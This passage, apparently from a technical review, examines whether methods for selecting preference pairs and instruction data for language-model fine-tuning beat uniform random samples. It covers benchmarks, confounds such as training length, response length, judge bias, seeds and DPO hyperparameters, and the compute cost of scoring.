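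Covering all the topics evenly accounts for little of DOTA's improvement. Sampling the same number of prompts from every cluster improved on uniform sampling by at most 0.4 points. The evidence for the adapted embeddings is less clear. In one test, the scores without adaptation are identical to those of uniform sampling for all three models, which suggests an error in the table. In another, skipping the 3% warm-up lowered scores on the open-ended tasks by 1.2 to 2.7 points.

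### Are on-policy candidates already informative?

Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection adds little because the model's own responses are already good training material. A random pair of these responses shows what the model currently does and where the judge disagrees. They also cite the superficial alignment hypothesis from *LIMA*, according to which strong pretrained models mostly need a change of style. On this view, a varied random sample is enough to make that change.

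Deng and colleagues' offline results give this some support, because selecting with BeeS helped least when the instruct model trained on its own responses, though the gain was still 4.85 points. In Zhang and colleagues' online experiment, models trained on all the pairs scored 2.9 to 4.7 points higher than models trained on a uniformly sampled 30%. Some of that difference may come from the additional updates, but the models trained on the random 30% clearly had more to learn from on-policy pairs. Selection also helped in Muldrew and colleagues' work, where the responses were on-policy too.

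On-policy responses expose ranking mistakes that a fixed dataset can miss, but training is still limited by what the model produces, according to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026). *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* likewise argues that a finite number of samples covers only part of the possible text. If every response to a prompt has the same fault, neither uniform sampling nor a selection rule can pick one without it.

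The evidence for the part of the explanation about strong models is mixed. In *CoAct*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested entropy and margin rules on reasoning tasks, using responses from the current model and 300 labels in each of four rounds. GPT-5 provided the labels and had access to the correct answers. They describe the margin rule as favouring pairs about which the model is least confident, the reverse of Muldrew and colleagues' choice. The table gives final accuracy for uniform sampling and for entropy and margin combined.

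| Model and task | Before tuning | Uniform | Entropy and margin | Selection gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 23.53 | 34.57 | 39.41 | 4.84 |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 4.62 | 12.07 | 13.07 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B, WebInstruct (physics) | 7.69 | 9.62 | 14.87 | 5.25 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 88.39 | 93.57 | 94.58 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 69.17 | 70.89 | 70.21 | −0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B, WebInstruct (physics) | 35.92 | 44.12 | 52.48 | 8.36 |

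Xu and colleagues conclude from GSM8K that selection matters less for stronger models. But the stronger model also had the largest gain in the table, on a task where it started at 36%. Room for improvement on the task may matter more than the model's general strength. A lack of room doesn't explain why active selection failed in Oh and colleagues' experiment, though. On harmlessness prompts with GPT-5-mini as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B reached a win rate of 85% with uniform sampling and only 66% with active selection, so the model could have improved well beyond what active selection achieved.

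In Xu and colleagues' own method, CoAct, adding pairs helped Llama more than choosing them better. The selection rule alone gave 36.38% on GSM8K, 1.8 points above uniform sampling. Adding pairs that the model had labelled itself, along with new prompts it had written, raised the score to 43.58% without more GPT-5 labels. To label a pair, the model answered the question eight times, then treated a response with the most common answer as chosen and one with the least common answer as rejected.

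The selection rule probably explains the negative result better than the source of the responses does. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues used off-policy responses from 30 models, so the candidates varied widely. For each UltraFeedback prompt, a rule picked one pair for labelling. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on the labelled pairs with DPO and averaged its improvement across GSM8K, IFEval, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2.0. Random pairs raised the average score by 4.6 points. A rule designed to pick the most uncertain comparisons raised it by only 1.6, and two rules designed to find the best responses raised it by 1.6 and 2.3.

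Two rules that selected pairs with a large predicted quality gap raised the average by 12.0 and 12.7 points. With these rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better results than 60,000 random ones. Melikidze and colleagues found that the rules for finding the best responses often paired two strong answers, leaving too little difference for the model to learn from. A poor rule therefore did worse than uniform sampling, even with varied off-policy candidates.

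## Replications, benchmarks and uncontrolled differences

Most published selection gains come from research groups that tested their own methods, each with its own datasets, subset sizes and baselines, so the results are hard to compare. For example, *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) reviews three studies of supervised fine-tuning that differ in the pool of examples, the number selected, the representation of examples, the similarity measure and the selection algorithm. A few groups have instead run many methods under one protocol.

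### Thirteen cleaning methods under one protocol

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested 13 ways of cleaning preference data on HH, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests. For each cleaned dataset, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the chosen responses, then trained it with DPO. They compared the result with a model trained the same way on the uncleaned dataset.

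Most of the methods flag suspect pairs, then either remove them or swap the chosen and rejected responses. One flags a pair when GPT-4o gives the rejected response a higher score. Another trains eight models on the dataset and flags the pairs with the smallest average margins. Four variants use a committee of six public reward models and flag a pair when all six or more than half, depending on the variant, score the rejected response higher. Three use IFD, which measures how much a prompt helps predict a response. The other two methods each keep 6,000 prompts, one selecting those with the most topic tags and the other those with the most varied tags.

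The table gives the average score from a separate reward model for eight of the 14 datasets' versions (uncleaned and cleaned). The figure in brackets is the percentage of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o preferred the cleaned model's answer or called a tie.

| Cleaning method | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 (49.0) | 4.19 (67.5) | 6.93 (73.0) | 5.66 (47.0) |
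| Smallest margins, remove | 6.33 (68.0) | 3.89 (68.0) | 6.48 (66.5) | 6.53 (63.5) |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 (61.5) | 4.05 (63.0) | 3.27 (52.5) | 5.21 (52.0) |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 (70.5) | 4.25 (65.0) | 8.48 (77.0) | 6.83 (75.0) |
| Majority vote, swap | 7.01 (69.5) | 4.03 (63.5) | 3.18 (55.0) | 5.46 (49.5) |
| Keep prompts with most tags | 6.72 (76.0) | 4.00 (63.5) | 7.03 (78.0) | 6.52 (55.0) |
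| Smallest IFD differences, remove | 5.82 (73.0) | 3.99 (69.0) | 7.11 (77.0) | 6.75 (65.0) |

Removing the pairs flagged by a majority gave the highest average reward on all four datasets, but the highest win-or-tie rate only on HelpSteer2. With 200 prompts, the win-or-tie rates have a standard error of about 3 points, so many of the leading methods are hard to tell apart. Because ties count as successes, a method with no effect would score above 50%. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods had rates of at least 58%, but only three raised the average reward.

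Majority-vote removal was still the most dependable method. With Llama-3-8B, it raised the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and loss function. Across five base models trained with DPO, it helped in all ten tests on HH and PKU-SafeRLHF but in only five of ten on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The benefit therefore seems to depend more on the dataset than on the loss. When Yeh and Li scored the Llama models with another reward model, QRM, training on uncleaned UltraFeedback gave better results than training on any of the 13 cleaned versions.

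Removing pairs gave a higher average reward than swapping their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority had flagged and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, which swapping the two responses can't fix. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues found that swapping labels helped, but they were training a reward model and had checked labels much more thoroughly.

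On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six reward models flag roughly halved the average reward, while removing every pair that a majority flags raised it by a third. This is strange because the first set is only part of the second. Unstable training could explain it, but Yeh and Li report no repeated runs. When a conference checklist asks about error bars, they point to scores from other reward models, which don't measure how much a second training run would differ.

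The benchmark also has no uniform samples, so its gains are differences from the full dataset, $S - F$, rather than selection gains. Randomly removing the same number of pairs would have provided the control. Cleaning changed the demonstrations used for supervised fine-tuning, so some of the improvement may have come before DPO began.

### Selection without preference pairs

Comparisons with random samples are more common in supervised fine-tuning. In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) compared four selection methods with three random samples, using LLaMA-7B and four datasets. The methods were selection by ChatGPT's grades, IFD, selection of the longest responses, and DEITA, which combines a quality score with a filter for similar examples. On AlpacaEval, only DEITA beat random selection consistently. On Dolly, which has 15,000 examples, IFD was the best method for selecting 5,000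 examples and the worst for selecting 10,000.

Results also differed between benchmarks. The correlation between AlpacaEval win rates and IFEval accuracy was weak for small subsets and almost negative for the largest. Diddee and Ippolito also drew random samples from only the examples that no method had selected, and these did worse than the others in most tests. The methods must therefore find some useful examples, but an ordinary random sample seems to contain enough of them.

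Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, ran the test on much larger pools of one million and 440,000 examples. They selected 10,000 examples with each of six methods and found none significantly better than five random draws. Methods that selected for variety generally did better than those that ranked examples by quality.

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested nine methods on pools of up to 5.8 million examples. The table gives average scores over seven benchmarks. For the first two columns, they selected a separate dataset for each benchmark, and for the last, one dataset for all seven.

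| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Highest IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Similarity by a small embedding model | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Selecting for high perplexity or high IFD was worse than random selection, and both did even worse with a larger pool, perhaps because it contained more odd examples that score highly on these measures. RDS+ compares the model's internal representation of each example with those of sample questions from the benchmarks. It performed best throughout, but it uses information about the target that random selection doesn't. When the sample questions came from Arena-Hard instead, RDS+ still beat random selection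 on this pool, but on the pool behind Tülu 3 it scored 67.3 and random selection scored 74.7.

Testing on a single chat benchmark would have been misleading. With 326,000 examples, the IFD selection scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, compared with 43.2 for balanced random selection. On SQuAD, a reading test, the IFD selection scored 17.0 and balanced random selection scored 87.9. Many preference-selection results rely mainly on AlpacaEval, so they could be misleading in the same way.

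Differences in the mix of sources can also be mistaken for an effect of quality. In the pool of 200,000, a model trained on an ordinary random sample scored 18.4 on AlpacaEval, while one trained on a balanced sample scored 33.2. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes an apparent "smaller is better" trend that arose because the subsets came from different versions of a corpus. In a controlled test, training on the 15,607 top-scoring examples gave 69.5, training on the same number of random examples gave 69.0, and training on all 62,562 gave 69.5. A uniform sample with the same proportion of examples from each source as the selected subset controls for the mix of sources.

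These findings may not carry over fully to preference pairs, because a pair's label can be reversed. At the start of DPO, every pair has the same gradient weight. If a share $\varepsilon$ of otherwise similar pairs have reversed labels, they cancel an equal number of correct ones, and the average update towards better responses is proportional to $1 - 2\varepsilon$. Reversing a quarter of the labels therefore halves the average update. Removing those pairs would restore it, while adding more data with the same error rate would not change it. A poor demonstration does less damage because it rarely teaches the exact opposite of a good one. Selection can therefore help more with preference pairs than with demonstrations, if it can find the reversed labels.

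The warning about scale may well apply to preference pairs too, since most selection experiments on them use a single dataset of around 60,000 pairs. Methods for supervised fine-tuning also looked good on small, single-source datasets before researchers tried them on larger pools. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026), which argues that coverage matters more than difficulty, compares each metric with random sampling at six sizes from 1% to 75% of the data. The same test on preference pairs would show whether a selection rule works only at the size its inventors chose.

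### Fewer pairs also mean fewer training steps

Experiments usually fix the number of passes over the data, so a smaller dataset gets fewer updates. With a batch size of 128 and two passes, the counts are:

| Run | Distinct pairs | Passes | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected or uniform subset | 6,000 | 2 | 94 |
| Full dataset | 60,000 | 2 | 938 |
| Subset with more passes | 6,000 | 20 | 938 |
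| Full dataset, stopped early | 12,000 | 1 | 94 |

The first two runs differ in both data and training length. The measured gain from quantity will be too large if 94 updates are too few, and too small or even negative if 938 are too many. Comparing a selected subset with a uniform one avoids this problem because both get 94 updates. *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026) makes the same distinction about its own experiments, which use one pass over the data at every dataset size.

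The difference in training length was larger in Yeh and Li's benchmark, which used one pass over the data and a batch size of 64. Training on the uncleaned HH dataset of 160,800 pairs took 2,513 updates, while training on 6,000 pairs chosen by tags took 94. The tag method's advantage on HH could come from the selected prompts or from the shorter training.

*Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) instead keeps the number of updates constant, giving subsets of 1,024 to 8,192 examples 1,024 updates each, with more passes over the smaller ones. Repeating a small subset may cause overfitting, for example with 20 passes over 6,000 preference pairs. Stopping the full run after 94 updates is no better as a test of quantity, because the model has then seen only a uniform sample of 12,000 pairs. It is more reliable to save several checkpoints of each model during training, pick the best one using separate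 prompts, and compare the best checkpoints from each dataset.

### Longer responses and judges with similar tastes

A scoring rule can favour long chosen responses without using length directly. Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025) found in *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy* that DEITA's widely used complexity score strongly favours long texts. They also cite earlier work in which choosing the longest responses beat more complex methods.

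Length can help for reasons other than judges' preference for long answers. Xia and colleagues grouped their examples by topic and selected by length within each group. On benchmarks that don't reward length as judges might, Llama-3-8B scored 56.2 and 55.5 with the two pools, above every random draw and every other selection method. Qwen2-7B did not improve. Long responses may contain more to learn from, and they also provide more text per update.

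To separate the effect of length from that of quality, researchers could draw a uniform sample whose chosen and rejected responses have the same distribution of lengths as those in the selected subset. Qi and colleagues ran a different test, dividing their margins by length. This did not improve the selected data, which they attribute to longer responses carrying more signal.

Length-controlled win rates correct for answer length in the evaluation but leave the training data unchanged, and they may remove real improvements. Geng and colleagues found that labelling their pairs with GPT-4o, instead of by model size, led to answers about 200 characters longer and a low AlpacaEval 2.0 score. They think the length correction caused the low score.

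The judge may also share preferences with the model that scored the data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measures how strongly judges favour models trained on text from a related model. The score was 19.3% when the text came from a model derived from the judge and the training used the same instructions. It was 8.9% when the two models came from the same series and 2.8% when they came from different series.

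Much of this bias should cancel when the selected and uniform subsets come from the same dataset, because the same models wrote the responses in both. A bias shared by the scorer and the judge doesn't cancel, because the scorer influenced only the selected subset. If both rate confident answers with many headings higher, selection will raise the win rate by teaching the model that style. Yeh and Li used a reward model outside the voting committee to score their results, but one of their two additional judges belongs to the same QRM family as a committee member. Judges from unrelated families, human ratings and benchmarks with definite answers are better controls.

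### Seeds, learning rates and β

Chance affects results through both the sample and the training run. In Xia and colleagues' tests on the million-example pool, the five random draws produced average scores from 57.0 to 59.3 for Qwen2-7B and from 51.6 to 54.0 for Llama-3-8B. The selection method SelectIT scored 58.0 on Qwen, so it would have appeared 1 point better than random selection if compared with the worst draw and 1.3 points worse if compared with the best.

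DPO can vary more than this. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 2.27 points on GSM8K over five DPO runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. If both arms of a comparison vary this much, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 3.2 points. With five runs of each, the standard error falls to 1.4 points. The paper also compares 19 variants with ordinary DPO. After correction for the number of comparisons, even a lead of 4.1 points was not significant. A group that tries ten selection rules and reports the best needs a similar correction.

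Repeated runs are still unusual, and some studies repeat only the baseline. Ivison and colleagues averaged results over three random samples but ran each selection method once. *Random Is Hard to Beat*, which studies online DPO, repeated both random sampling and the selection methods. A fixed selection rule always returns the same subset, but training on that subset still needs several seeds.

Hyperparameters can favour one dataset over another. Mahadik and Golebiowski (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, found that the best DPO settings do not transfer between training datasets and that the best learning rate varies with model size. A setting tuned on the full dataset may therefore be wrong for a tenth of it, and even two subsets of equal size may need different settings.

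Results from an earlier method called β-DPO show how much this can matter for selection by margin. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, reproduce its win rates after training on pairs with a small or large reward gap:

| Training pairs | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.3$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 43 | 37 | 33 |
| Large gap | 7 | 28 | 31 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting in selection experiments, the small-gap pairs look far better, but at 0.5 the two kinds of pairs are almost equal. If an experiment tests only one value of $\beta$, poor results caused by that setting can be wrongly attributed to the data.

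The remedy is to tune each arm separately. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) describes such a procedure for comparing algorithms, which tests four learning rates for most values of $\beta$. *Train on Validation (ToV)* instead tunes for the uniform sample and uses the same settings for the selected one, which takes fewer runs but puts the selection method at a disadvantage. Mahadik and Golebiowski found that validation loss correlates only weakly with benchmark performance, which makes it a poor guide to the best settings.

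### The cost of offline selection

Selecting a tenth of the data cuts training by 90% but requires scoring the full dataset first. *When Data Selection Pays for Itself* (2026) distinguishes two comparisons. One holds training compute equal and tests whether the selected data are better. The other sets a joint budget for scoring and training, so the selected data must be good enough to make up for the training displaced by scoring.

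A rough calculation shows the difference for preference pairs. Ivison and colleagues estimate that training a model on a text takes three times as much compute per token as reading the text with it. DPO also runs the reference model, so one training pass over a pair takes about as much compute as four readings. The table applies this to an 8-billion-parameter model trained for two passes, and its unit is one reading of a pair by that model. It assumes that all pairs are equally long and BeeS uses an 8-billion-parameter reward model and a 3-billion-parameter model tuned for two passes on 2,000 pairs.

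| Plan | Scoring | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60,000 pairs | 0 | 480,000 | 480,000 |
| 6,000 uniformly sampled pairs | 0 | 48,000 | 48,000 |
| 6,000 pairs by explicit margin | 60,000 | 48,000 | 108,000 |
| 6,000 pairs by BeeS | 111,000 | 48,000 | 159,000 |

BeeS uses a third of the compute needed to train on everything, but more than three times that needed for a uniform sample of equal size. The same compute would be enough to train on nearly 20,000 uniformly sampled pairs. Deng and colleagues compared BeeS with only 6,000 uniformly sampled pairs, so the gains they report from selection don't show which method is better when both use the same total compute. The extra uniform pairs might close part of the gap where more data helps a lot.

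Scoring can easily take more time or money than it saves. In Yeh and Li's benchmark, DPO took less than 1.5 hours per model on four H200 GPUs. For HH, on the same hardware, the six-model vote took up to 6 hours, the eight-model margin method took up to 16 hours, and tagging took more than 24 hours, although faster software would shorten the tagging. GPT-4o's judgments cost about $350. In supervised fine-tuning, Diddee and Ippolito put the cost of selecting from the 52,000 Alpaca examples at $111 with IFD and $34 with DEITA, compared with $16 for training on all of them.

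Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, found that many powerful data selection methods are almost never the best use of a compute budget that covers both selection and training. By their estimate, the model being trained should be about five times as large as a model that scores examples by perplexity, and ten times as large as one that uses gradients. Scale can also help, as RDS+ became more efficient than random selection when Ivison and colleagues selected about 326,000 examples or more.

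A group can spread the computation for scoring across several models by reusing scores. Explicit margins from a reward model stay valid for any model trained on the same pairs, but a difficulty score made for one model may need recomputing for the next. In online training, new responses must be scored in every round, and the overhead can reach twentyfold.

Offline selection does not reduce the cost of labelling. Lee and colleagues estimate that a human label costs 67 US cents, so labelling 60,000 pairs costs about $40,000, whether a group then trains on all of them or on a tenth.
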